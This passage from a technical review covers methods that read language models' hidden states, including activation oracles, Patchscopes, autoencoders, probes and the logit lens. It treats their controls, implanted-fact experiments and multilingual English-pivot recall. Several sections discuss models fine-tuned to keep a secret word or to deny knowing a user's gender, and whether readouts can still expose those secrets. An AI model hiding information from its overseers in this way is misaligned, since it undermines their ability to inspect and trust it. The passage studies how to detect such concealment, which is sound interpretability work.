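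Karvonen and colleagues called this route to an answer *text inversion*, crediting the concern to Li and colleagues. They responded by testing activation oracles on information that the input text doesn't contain, including the secret words described earlier and the biographies of invented people. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda point out in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) that text inversion could explain the results of any method that reads hidden states. It is especially likely for oracles, because about 600,000 of their million training examples train them to predict the words before or after a state.

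*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the work by Jakkli and colleagues, proposes two standard checks: using tasks that can't be solved by recovering the text, and running the oracle without any hidden states to see whether it is answering from its own weights. In their tests on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle did as well or better without the hidden states, because it was a fine-tuned Qwen model whose weights already contained the facts.

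Running the oracle without the state would be much less informative for our example. If the question is "What is this country's currency?", the oracle will do badly because nothing in its input identifies the country. Adding the state at "Spain" will improve the answer even if the state supplies only the name. The improvement would rule out an answer based on the question alone, but not text inversion.

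To rule out text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues kept the words the same and changed the hidden states by changing the earlier context. They gave a model some puzzles in full and others with a key fact missing, then found 54 neutral phrases in its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". They forced the model to produce the same phrase in both versions and gave the oracle the states for that phrase. When asked whether the model was missing information, the oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

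This is good evidence that the oracle's answers were of little use here, but weaker evidence that the states had no effect on it. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. When asked whether a model had deferred to its user's opinion, one oracle answered correctly only half the time. Yet the probability it gave to "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a random case of deference than for a random case without it 83% of the time. A difference between two states can therefore change an oracle's probabilities without changing its answer. Comparing those probabilities for the 54 phrases would have been a more sensitive test.

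In other tests, oracles did better than a model that read the text. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to go back on its reasoning, at 2,300 points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. In more than half of these cases, a language model could also answer from the preceding text, so only about 5% of the oracle's answers gave a reason that the language model couldn't. Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle, given the last 50 hidden states, explained such reversals better than Qwen3-8B did from the full text.

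A follow-up by Jakkli and colleagues makes these successes less convincing. They edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model had a new reason to change course. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, but each of those answers repeated a keyword from just before the point where they read the states. These tests also concern what a model is about to do, so success on them doesn't show that an oracle can read stored facts about a country.

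### The same text in different models

The text can also stay the same while the inspected model changes. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of four open models to hint at a secret word without saying it. Each model had one copy for "moon", one for "ship" and one for "snow". They read the copies with natural language autoencoders trained on the original models.

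The prompts were the same for all three copies and contained none of the words. At the positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time, depending on the model, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text and the verbaliser were the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from the hidden states. The 2.8% is also an estimate of the false-positive rate, an estimate that the comparisons of patching with probes lacked. A description was therefore at least four times as likely to name a word when the copy had learned that word as when it had learned another.

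In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested activation oracles on copies of Qwen3-8B with secret words. When a copy gave a hint, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 93% of the time. This alone doesn't answer the objection, because the oracle could have recovered the text of the hint and guessed the word from it. But when copies trained to be helpful produced controlled, uninformative text, recovery of the secret word remained strong. It was harder for copies trained to refuse.

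They also found that an oracle can fail to report information that is in the states. Oracles trained on the states of a copy with a particular secret word became worse at naming that word. For the copies where the effect was clearest, accuracy was 35%, compared with 94% for the oracle trained on the original model. A probe could still recover the word from inside the oracle that failed to name it.

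Secret words may be unusually easy to read because they matter to everything these copies have been trained to do, and fine-tuning may add a strong, constant signal to the copies' hidden states. By contrast, a country's currency is only one of many facts a model might retrieve when it processes the country's name. These experiments show that readouts can report something the inspected model learned that isn't in the text, but not how often they would do so for an ordinary fact.

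Denamganaï didn't add a secret, but tested for something else the text doesn't settle, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. In both models tested, a linear probe found this information in the hidden state, so here the state held more than the text. But language models recovered little of it from the readouts that produce words, which were an autoencoder's descriptions, an oracle's answers and the output of the logit lens.

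### Recognising the entity

A defender of these readouts could reply that recovering the entity is already a finding about the inspected model. In the patching experiments, for example, the state at the end of "Paris Hilton" identified the person only from layer 5, after the model had combined several tokens and worked out what they refer to. A text-only control can't show this because it has no layers to compare. It also can't show how the inspected model interpreted an ambiguous name such as "Jordan". A readout of the state may reveal whether the model took it to be the country or the basketball player, while another model reading the same text would reveal only its own interpretation.

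This is a good reply to the claim that text inversion makes a readout worthless, but it doesn't apply to attributes, which the decoding model itself could still be supplying.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) recovers text from a hidden state and answers the question in separate steps, which makes it easier to see where the answer came from. The inversion model that recovers the text never receives the question, so the question can't influence what it writes. If its output for the state at "Spain" is only "Spain", and a second model uses that output to answer "euro", the second model must have supplied the currency.

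We can conclude that the attribute came from the state only if the decoding model could not have supplied it alone or would have given a different answer. Li and colleagues suggest using facts taught only to the inspected model, facts from after the decoding model's training data ends, or questions to which the two models give different answers. Croatia, which replaced the kuna with the euro in 2023, could be used for the last kind of test. Suppose a recent decoding model answers "euro" when given the country's name as text, and an older inspected model answers "kuna". If the decoding model switches to "kuna" when it receives the older model's state, but not when it receives a newer model's state, the older model's state is the likely source of the answer.

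## Facts implanted in one model: whose knowledge does the description report?

Two models might disagree about Croatia's currency, but such disagreements over familiar facts are rare. Researchers can create as many differences in knowledge as they like by inventing people and fine-tuning the inspected model on their biographies. They then question a decoding model that has never seen those biographies.

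### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, *PersonaQA*, with 72 invented people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B on these roughly 36,000 texts. The dataset has three versions, which differ in how easily a person's attributes can be guessed from their name.

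| Version | Example name | Country | Sport | What the name gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-correlated | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | Cricket | A likely country, and tastes common there |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | Skiing | Nothing, though a common answer may be right by luck |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball | Nothing, and the answers are invented words too |

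They ran the inspected model on a sentence that was not in the training texts, "My name is" followed by a name. They then read its hidden states with Patchscopes and with the verbaliser trained on the LatentQA data, using prompts such as "The favorite food of x".

On the fantasy version, both readouts scored zero on all six attributes, although the inspected model had learned most of these facts. When prompted directly, the Llama model correctly completed between 50% (board games) and 92% (music genres) of them.

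The zeros have more than one possible cause. To answer "Veloria", a decoding model has to spell out a word it was never trained on, and it might fail even if the state clearly marked the person as Velorian. The shuffled version avoids this problem because "France" and "skiing" are ordinary words, and the decoding model lacks only their link to the name.

On the shuffled version, the verbaliser scored close to zero on the facts the inspected model had learned. It scored much higher when Li and colleagues compared the same kind of output with the original facts, which they had never taught that model. The table gives the verbaliser's results for Llama.

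| Attribute | Model taught the originals, scored on the originals | Model taught the shuffled facts, scored on the shuffled facts | Model taught the shuffled facts, scored on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

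When the inspected model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the verbaliser would therefore usually have named Pakistan as his country. Except on food, it named the original facts at least as accurately when the inspected model had learned different facts as when it had learned the original ones. Patchscopes scored within five points of its earlier results on the original facts whichever set the model had learned, so teaching the model those facts had made no visible difference.

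Li and colleagues conclude that the decoding model mostly drew on its own world knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the inspected model is also a Llama model and must have linked the name "Mohammad Aziz" with Pakistan before the fine-tuning. The state at the name may still carry that association, so "Pakistan" could have come from either model. The experiment does show that the readouts missed what fine-tuning had added.

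Patchscopes scored 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games on the shuffled facts, but it had 32 attempts at each answer. Li and colleagues prompted an ordinary Llama model 32 times without giving it any hidden state, and counted a fact as correct if any attempt was right. That model scored 0.19 for both, so lucky guesses account for most of Patchscopes' apparent success.

### Teaching the decoding model instead

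Li and colleagues next enlarged the fantasy version to 200 people and limited each attribute to ten possible answers. In the first test, the inspected model had learned about all 200 people. The decoding model had learned about 160 of them, including the foods and sports of the invented world, and the test used the other 40. This test also included a logistic probe. The reverse test used an ordinary Llama as the inspected model, so only the decoding model had learned anything about this world.

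| Attribute | Taught inspected model: Patchscopes | Taught inspected model: verbaliser | Taught inspected model: probe | Untaught inspected model: Patchscopes | Untaught inspected model: verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
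| Sport | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The readouts' average scores both rose slightly when the inspected model contained no facts about these people. If the readouts were reporting that model's knowledge, the scores should have fallen to the guessing rate. This is the study's strongest evidence that the decoding model supplies the answers.

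However, the decoding model hadn't learned about the 40 people in the first test, whereas in the reverse test, according to Li and colleagues, it had learned the names. The first set of scores could therefore have come from the inspected model's states and the second from the decoding model's memory, and their similarity could be a coincidence.

The results for sports make this unlikely. When prompted directly, the decoding model gave the right sport for 97% of the people it had learned about. If it had recognised the names in the reverse test, it should have done very well on sports, but the verbaliser scored only 0.26 and Patchscopes 0.35. In both tests, it looks more like the model was choosing from a short list of possible answers. If so, the decoding model did supply the answers, but from general familiarity with the invented world rather than from what it had learned about each person.

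### What the probe result means

The inspected model had learned about all 200 people, including the 40 test people, so its states could contain the right answers. The probe was trained only on other people, whose facts included every possible answer, and unlike the decoding models, it was not trained on the biographies. If the probe did better than guessing, that would be good evidence that the state at the end of the name carries the implanted facts.

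The probe probably beat guessing on some attributes. With ten equally common answers, a random guess would be right 10% of the time, and the probe scored 18% to 38%. But the answers may not have been equally common. If three in eight people shared a favourite food, a probe that always named that food would also score 38%. Training a second probe on random labels, as Hewitt and Liang recommend, would show how much of the score came from such regularities.

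The low scores also don't show that the facts are missing. Li and colleagues fitted the probe's weights on a state of 4,096 numbers using only about 16 people per answer, and they ran the fitting procedure for only five iterations. With 40 test people, a score of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 40%.

For countries, the inspected model got only 20% right when prompted, so the probe's 18% may be nearly all there was to find. For sports, the model got 97% right and the probe 25%. Most of what the model could say about sports was either absent from that hidden state, stored there in a form that a linear classifier can't read, or too hard for a probe to learn to read from so small a training set.

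The verbaliser's average was about the same as the probe's. Bauer and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they trained activation oracles on narrow tasks about a model's written reasoning. The oracles regularly matched linear probes but never did significantly better.

### Activation oracles on the shuffled facts

Karvonen and colleagues report more success. The original data were not public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They fine-tuned models on these texts and read the fine-tuned models' states with oracles trained only on states from before fine-tuning. When asked questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", the oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, the oracle was right 35% of the time.

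The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues' verbaliser, trained only on the LatentQA data, averaged about 4% on the shuffled facts. An oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained on that data alone also did poorly on Qwen3-8B. Most of the improvement on that model came from adding the yes-or-no questions and the task of predicting nearby tokens to the training.

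Other differences in the setup may also have helped the oracles:

- They received complete questions, while Li and colleagues' verbaliser received phrases to complete.
- Karvonen and colleagues added the rescaled states to the oracle's own states, whereas the verbaliser's states were overwritten.
- They accepted alternative names for about ten answers, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey".
- The inspected models had learned their facts well, recalling over 80% of them when asked directly.

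For the main figures, the oracles read the states of the whole sentence. They did worse when given only the state at the last token of the name, so 14% overestimates what they can read from the entity state alone.

Some of the 14% may also come from better guessing. Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles with different amounts of training on the same inspected models. Training could teach an oracle to answer briefly and to name popular foods, which would raise its score even if it got no information from the states. One could test this directly by feeding states from the original model, which never learned the biographies, to the same oracle and scoring its answers against the same shuffled facts. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the 35% on Haiku, because many of the answers apply to only three to five of the 100 people.

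Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the facts may not be robustly encoded in the states, because the fine-tuned models correctly answered only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, close to chance. Yet for Llama and Qwen, the oracles answered such questions better than the inspected models did. This suggests that the facts reached the states and that the inspected models had trouble with the yes-or-no format, on which the oracles had trained extensively. Karvonen and colleagues also cite the probe's average of 25% as a rough guide to what is achievable, but a probe with so little training data doesn't set an upper limit.

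### Secret words and other single secrets

A fact that affects everything a model writes is easier to read than one of 600 facts about invented people. Karvonen and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to treat every user as being of one particular gender but deny having this information. Their oracle chose the right gender about 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fine-tuning data for these models and the secret-word models was 90% ordinary conversation, to make the secret less conspicuous in the hidden states.

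Secret words are a good test because the decoding model can already produce all the words and lacks only the information about which one a particular copy has learned. Copies with different words also serve as controls for one another, as in Torrielli and colleagues' experiment with "moon", "ship" and "snow". The table gives, for each model in that experiment, the percentage of positions in the shared text at which the description contained each kind of word.

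| Inspected model | The copy's own word | Either of the other two copies' words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

For example, at one token of a prompt asking for the secret word, the descriptions for the three copies of Gemma-3-12B mentioned moon trivia, word associations for "ship", and vocabulary for snow and ice. The last column combines two wrong words, so the false-positive rate for any one word is about half the figure shown.

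In the Llama copies, the descriptions named the secret word at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% of positions in the model's reply. The word was readable while the model was still processing the question, so the descriptions weren't just reflecting a hint the model was about to write. This resembles reading a fact at an entity's name before the text asks about it.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) builds the control into the readout by subtracting the original model's state from the fine-tuned copy's state and having the autoencoder describe the difference. Ideally, the subtraction removes what both models derive from the text and leaves what fine-tuning added. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most copies, and further training on such differences improved results for copies left out of that training.

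The same study found that autoencoders still reconstruct the states of lightly fine-tuned copies well, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model. This makes it less likely that readouts fail on implanted facts simply because fine-tuning has changed the states too much. But the PersonaQA experiments used different readouts and fine-tuning, so such changes could still explain some of their low scores.

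Li and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may need training on the same facts as the model it reads. The secret-word results show that this isn't always necessary, and shared training can even make the verbaliser worse. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments, some oracles became worse at naming a copy's secret word. Because an oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, these oracles may have inherited that model's training never to say the word. An oracle may also raise the probability of the right word, or name something closely related, without producing the word.

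### A two-by-two design

To separate the two models' contributions, an experiment has to vary what each one knows.

| | Decoding model knows the fact | Decoding model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected model knows the fact | A high score could come from either model | A score above guessing means that the readout conveys the inspected model's knowledge |
| Inspected model doesn't know it | A score above guessing means that the decoding model supplies the fact | The score is the guessing rate |

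Let s(I, D) be the share of right answers, where I is 1 if the inspected model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't, and D is the same for the decoding model. Then

knowledge conveyed from the inspected model = s(1, 0) − s(0, 0)

knowledge supplied by the decoding model = s(0, 1) − s(0, 0)

The decoding model will almost always have learned a famous fact such as Spain's currency, in which case the likelihood ratio of a hit is s(1, 1) / s(0, 1).

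Li and colleagues come closest to testing all four combinations of which model, inspected or decoding, had learned the shuffled facts. In their test of entity descriptions, they inserted the inspected model's state at a name into a prompt that listed other names with their attributes, and repeated this for the first ten layers. Accuracy was 1% to 3% when neither model had learned the facts, 2% to 3% when only the inspected model had, and 19% to 35% when both had. Teaching the facts to the inspected model alone therefore made almost no difference. But they give no result for when only the decoding model had learned them. If accuracy were also about a third in that case, the answers would be coming from the decoding model. If it were near zero, the facts would be coming from the state, but in a form that only a model with the same fine-tuning could use.

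In another test by Li and colleagues, some knowledge did pass to a decoding model that lacked it. They gave the inspected model a person's shuffled attributes, followed by "Their name is", and inserted the final state into a model that had learned the same people with their original attributes. For states from the last two layers tested, the output contained part of the right name 14% of the time, compared with zero when neither model had learned the shuffled facts. It never contained the full name. Li and colleagues explain that the inspected model was already about to output the first name, which the logit lens could also have shown. So patching can convey an implanted association, at least when the answer is the next word.

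A complete version of the experiment would use the same names in all four cells and check by direct prompting what each model has learned. A decoding model meant not to know the facts should still know the possible answers, which it could learn from biographies of other people in the same invented world. Otherwise a score of zero may only mean that it can't produce the word. The probe also needs a control, such as a second probe fitted on states from a model that never learned the biographies. If the second probe scored just as well, the first must be relying on patterns in the names or on how common each answer is.

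Teaching the two models conflicting facts, as in the Croatia example, would make each individual answer more informative. If the models had learned two different countries for Mohammad Aziz, neither of them Pakistan, the answer "Pakistan" would suggest an association with the name that either model could have had before the experiment.

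## Reading facts in other languages: does the answer appear in English first?

A model can fail to state a fact in one language that it states correctly in another. In *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), the open model Llama-3.2-3B answered 61% of factual prompts correctly in English, but only 2% of prompts from the same set of facts in Chinese. Researchers can study such a gap without implanting anything in the model, because a correct English answer shows that the model has the fact. A readout of the hidden states may then show how far the model gets toward producing the answer when the prompt is in Chinese.

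### Measuring the language of a state

The usual method is to prompt the model in one language and apply the logit lens to the state at the last token of the prompt, after every layer. The researcher then tracks the answer in English and in the prompt's language. If w is the answer in one of the languages and START(w) is the set of tokens that can begin it, its score at layer ℓ is

P(w, ℓ) = Σ p(t | h(ℓ)), over all tokens t in START(w)

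where p is the probability that the lens gives. Some studies track the answer's rank instead. A language in which the intermediate states read out, although prompt and answer are in another, is a *pivot language*.

The method works only if the answer is written differently in English and in the language of the prompt. The word "euro" is the same in English, French and Spanish, so we can't tell from a Spanish prompt about Spain's currency which language the model used. Asking in Japanese avoids this problem because the Japanese word is ユーロ.

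These readings come from the end of the prompt, not from the entity state. Finding "euro" there is evidence that the model retrieved the fact, but it doesn't show that the state at "Spain" contained it.

### Llama-2's detour through English

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of measurement, using the three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). About 90% of Llama-2's training text is English and 0.13% is Chinese. In the paper's translation task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", which the model should translate as 花. In a repetition task, the model only copies a Chinese word. In a cloze task, it fills in a missing word from a description, such as "ball" for something used in soccer and basketball. The paper uses 139 Chinese words that are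 single tokens and have single-token English translations. It also tests German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English equivalents.

In the translation and cloze tasks, all three models went through the same phases. In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese answer had noticeable probability, and the lens's output was close to uniform over the vocabulary. Around the middle, the probability of the English word ("flower") rose sharply. The probability of the Chinese word rose slowly, overtook that of the English word, and then climbed steeply in the last five layers. In the repetition task, Chinese rose together with English, perhaps because the word was already in the prompt. For the other three languages, English rose first even in the repetition task.

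Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space" closer to English words than to Chinese ones, so that "flower" is the nearest label for a concept that belongs to no particular language. They don't conclude that the model translates the prompt into English and then starts again. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final output, here in Chinese, and so would tend to hide an English stage.

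### Recalling facts in Llama-3.2-3B

Of those tasks, only the cloze task requires knowledge, and it concerns the meanings of words. To test facts about entities, Lu and colleagues wrote prompts for 477 facts in ten relations, including 51 currencies, in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish.

On the Japanese prompts that Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly, the English answer began to rise in the lens's ranking at about layer 10 of 28. By layer 21 it ranked first on average. The Japanese answer then rose and overtook it in the last few layers.

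Most non-English prompts got a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues sorted all 2,385 of them by whether the English answer ranked first at layer 21:

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| English answer first at layer 21 | 385 | 407 |
| English answer not first at layer 21 | 123 | 1,470 |

They treat the 407 cases, 21.7% of the errors, as failures of translation, where the model had the answer in English but didn't produce it in the prompt's language. They treat the other 1,470 errors as failures of recall.

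The boundary between the two groups is less sharp than the table suggests. About a quarter of the right answers (123 of 508) came without the English answer ranking first at layer 21, so either the lens missed it or the model answered without it. The scoring also accepts any token that appears in the English answer, which could be a meaningless fragment. The share of prompts with an English hit stayed between 33% and 36% from layer 21 to layer 25, then jumped to 52% at layer 26. Most of the hits at layer 26 were on prompts the model got wrong, so they look more like stray fragments than late recall.

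Some of the published example prompts contain mistakes as well. The French currency prompt uses the Spanish name for Brazil, and the Spanish one uses the French name. If the full dataset has many such mistakes, the prompts caused some of the failures.

### Two repairs

Llama-3.2-3B translates much better than its factual answers suggest. When Lu and colleagues gave it the English answers and asked for translations, it got 56% right, compared with 21% of the factual prompts. The late MLP layers do most of the work in both tasks, but the cosine similarity between their activations was only about 0.5. Lu and colleagues therefore computed a *translation vector* from the states at the last token:

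Δ = (mean state on translation prompts) − (mean state on factual prompts)

They added it to the model's state at layer 21 during factual prompts. Among prompts where the English answer was readable, the share with a correct final answer rose from 40% to 68%, averaged over the five languages.

Their second repair is meant to improve recall. At the last token of an English prompt, a word for the relation, such as "currency", often tops the lens's list before the answer does. At layer 16 this happened on 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the figure for other languages considerably. Lu and colleagues averaged the layer-3 states from prompts with such examples, then doubled this *recall vector* and added it to prompts without examples. Each vector is the same for every language and relation. The table gives accuracy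 in per cent on test facts.

| Prompt language | Unchanged | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2 | 25 | 36 | 42 |
| Japanese | 6 | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| Korean | 10 | 24 | 29 | 29 |
| French | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| Spanish | 36 | 41 | 54 | 53 |
| English | 61 | 59 | 72 | 64 |

These gains are large even though the vectors contain nothing about any particular fact. In many of the 1,470 "recall failures", the fact was evidently already stored in the model.

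The vectors may not repair what Lu and colleagues say they repair. The recall vector also raised accuracy in English by 11 points, where no translation is needed, so part of its effect may be to make the model answer at once instead of continuing the sentence in some other way. The translation vector could work like this too, because it comes from prompts that end in "Translation:" and call for a single word. On the Chinese test prompts, the English answer ranked first at layer 21 in 18% of cases, yet the model produced the Chinese answer in none of them. It would be odd for a model that can translate to fail every time, unless it had not identified the prompt as calling for an answer. Lu and colleagues also report that before the repair, the top token was often something like "WHAT".

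Evidence that doesn't depend on the lens also supports a shared route. For each relation, Lu and colleagues found the five attention heads that mattered most for English prompts and switched them off. This badly disrupted correct answers in other languages but hardly changed wrong ones. They conclude that the model fails when it doesn't use these heads.

Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave better results than the vectors, and so did fine-tuning, on average. Asking the model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back did worse, because errors accumulated over the three steps.

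### "London" but not "Londres"

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, also trace many errors to the last layers, where the model moves from a shared representation to a particular language. They bypassed the computation in those layers with a linear shortcut, which improved both accuracy and agreement between languages.

OLMo-2-7B, a model trained mostly on English, fails in the same way. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) give a Spanish example in which "London" ranks high in the later layers while "Londres" stays far down. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on parallel questions in 12 languages, rewarding correct answers in the right language and adding a bonus when all 12 were correct. After training, "Londres" overtook "London" in the example. On a separate test in which the model writes its own answer, accuracy rose from 24.6% to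 33.0% in seven of the training languages and from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten others.

However, most of this gain came from fixing incoherent answers, such as a random number or the word "what", which were the most common failure before training. Little of it came from better translation, such as answering "Londres" instead of "London". This fits the suspicion that Lu and colleagues' vectors work partly by getting the model to answer at all.

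Among the other errors in Spanish, French and Russian, the model often gave the right answer in English. In languages with scripts more distant from English, it more often answered in the right language but got the fact wrong. Someone measuring knowledge should score these two kinds of error differently, because a model that answers a Spanish question with "London" instead of "Londres" has still stated the fact correctly.

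### Models with other pivots

Whether the answer appears in English first depends on the model's training data. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three 13-billion-parameter models on tasks like those of Wendler and colleagues. With Japanese as the target language, Llama-2's middle layers read out in English. Swallow, which is Llama-2 with further training on mostly Japanese text, gave a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp, trained from the start on equal amounts of both, gave almost no English when it repeated Japanese words or filled in missing ones. For other target languages, LLM-jp's intermediate language varied, with Japanese stronger than English for Chinese but weaker for French.

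Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked at whole sentences. They had each model write 720 of them and counted how many words had an English equivalent in the lens's output. For Mandarin, where no word shares its spelling with English, the results were:

| Model | Training languages listed | Words that pass through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
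| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The share of words that appear in English first falls as the number of training languages rises, but the four models also differ in size and design, so the cause is not established. In all four, nouns and verbs appeared in English first most often. In a French sentence, Llama decoded "water", "lake" and "sun" in English first, but not "du" or "le". Attributes such as currencies and capitals are nouns, so they are among the words most likely to appear in English first.

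English appears even in Aya's hidden states. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found several languages, including Japanese, active in layers 20 to 27 of the 8-billion-parameter version as it translated from English into Chinese. English was the strongest, though some of it may reflect the English word in the prompt. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, avoided this problem by translating only between other languages. English was still present, but it was a weaker competitor in Aya-23 and the multilingual model Apertus than in Llama-2. They also found that different readouts give different languages for the same state, and *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) found that the language a Jacobian lens shows can depend on the text used to fit the lens.

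Newer models still differ in this way. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 moves to English at an earlier layer than two Japanese-trained models do. The test used difficult science questions written in English, so the result is weak evidence about how models recall facts in Japanese.

English words can also become more probable without any answer appearing. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked English function words, such as "the", in a model going from English to Norwegian Nynorsk. Their combined probability rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. With Russian as the target, Cyrillic characters stayed at 5–10% until layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33. The middle layers apparently default to English whatever the content. To show that a model has retrieved a fact, a study therefore has to track the answer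 itself, as Lu and colleagues did, rather than the total probability of English.

### Does leaving English make answers less consistent?

If facts are easiest to reach through English, a model that works in the prompt's own language might give less consistent answers. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested this with multiple-choice questions and three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. At intermediate layers, they measured the ratio of the probability of the answer choices in the prompt's language to that of the same choices in English. They checked whether languages with a higher ratio had less consistent answers.

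This was true in many of the tests. On a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation between the ratio and consistency was −0.4 for the smallest Qwen model, −0.2 for the middle one and zero for the largest. On a commonsense test in only ten languages, it was about −0.9 for all three. The larger models leaned more towards the prompt's language and were still more accurate, so working outside English can't be harmful in itself.

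The correlation may also come from tokenisation. Tokenisers cut rare scripts into many small pieces, and once the first piece of a word is known, the next ones are often easy to predict. That would raise the score of the native answers in the very languages where the model is weakest. Lim and colleagues did run a more direct test by pushing the hidden states towards those of parallel English prompts. This made small models more accurate, and pushing in the opposite direction made them less accurate. Large models changed little.

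Models still often answer the same factual question differently in different languages. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, sampled answers from Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 in six languages and measured the distance between the distributions of answers, with 0 meaning identical. The average distance was 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for people's occupations. Some distance would arise by chance with 20 samples per question, and many people have more than one occupation. Telling Gemma to take the perspective of someone from a German or Bulgarian background often shifted its English answers towards the ones it gave in that language. At least some of the differences therefore come from which answer the model selects, not from which answers it has.

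### Counting facts the model doesn't say

In Lu and colleagues' data, the model's final answer is correct for 21% of the non-English prompts. Also counting the cases where the English answer is readable at layer 21 raises this to 38%, while asking in English gives 61%. So the lens reveals facts that the model fails to state in the prompt's language, but it misses many others that the model states when asked in English. The English prompt is therefore a better test of whether the model has a fact at all, though the lens helps to show where the answer gets lost.

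Even the 407 cases where the fact was readable but the model answered wrongly need a control. If the lens tends to give "dollar" after any question about money, it will be right for many countries whether or not the model has retrieved anything about them. Scoring each prompt's reading against the answers for other countries would give the false-positive rate. A probe trained on states from English prompts and tested on states from Chinese ones could provide another check. It would show whether the two sets of states share a representation of the fact, even if that representation doesn't resemble an English word.

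An English reading can also be wrong even when the final answer is right. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2, in Japanese, which month the school year begins in Japan. The middle layers gave "September" and "nine", which fit American schools, and only the later layers gave the correct month, April. Swallow showed the wrong month at a single layer, and LLM-jp didn't show this bias. This is one example from a small set of questions, but an auditor who took the middle layers' reading as the model's real answer would have concluded that Llama-2 had the month wrong.

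## Is the English reading in the model or in the instrument?

When a Japanese prompt asks for Spain's currency, a lens may show "euro" in the middle layers and ユーロ only near the end. The model may be translating the question into English, recalling the answer and translating it back. Or the middle layers may represent the euro as a concept shared by all languages, which lies closer to the English word's output vector than to the Japanese one. A third possibility is that the English comes from the lens. English words are more often single tokens, and the output matrix was trained mostly on English text, so a lens might return an English word even when the hidden state encodes nothing specific to English.

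These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | A different readout of the same state | States for one concept, averaged over several languages | Steering with vectors made from English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English and back | Should also give English | Should still work, because every language leads to the same English word | Should work best |
| Shared concepts near English words | May give another language | Should still work | Should work about as well as vectors from other languages |
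| A lens that favours English | Should give another language if it lacks the same bias | No prediction | Should have no advantage |

### How a neutral state can read out in English

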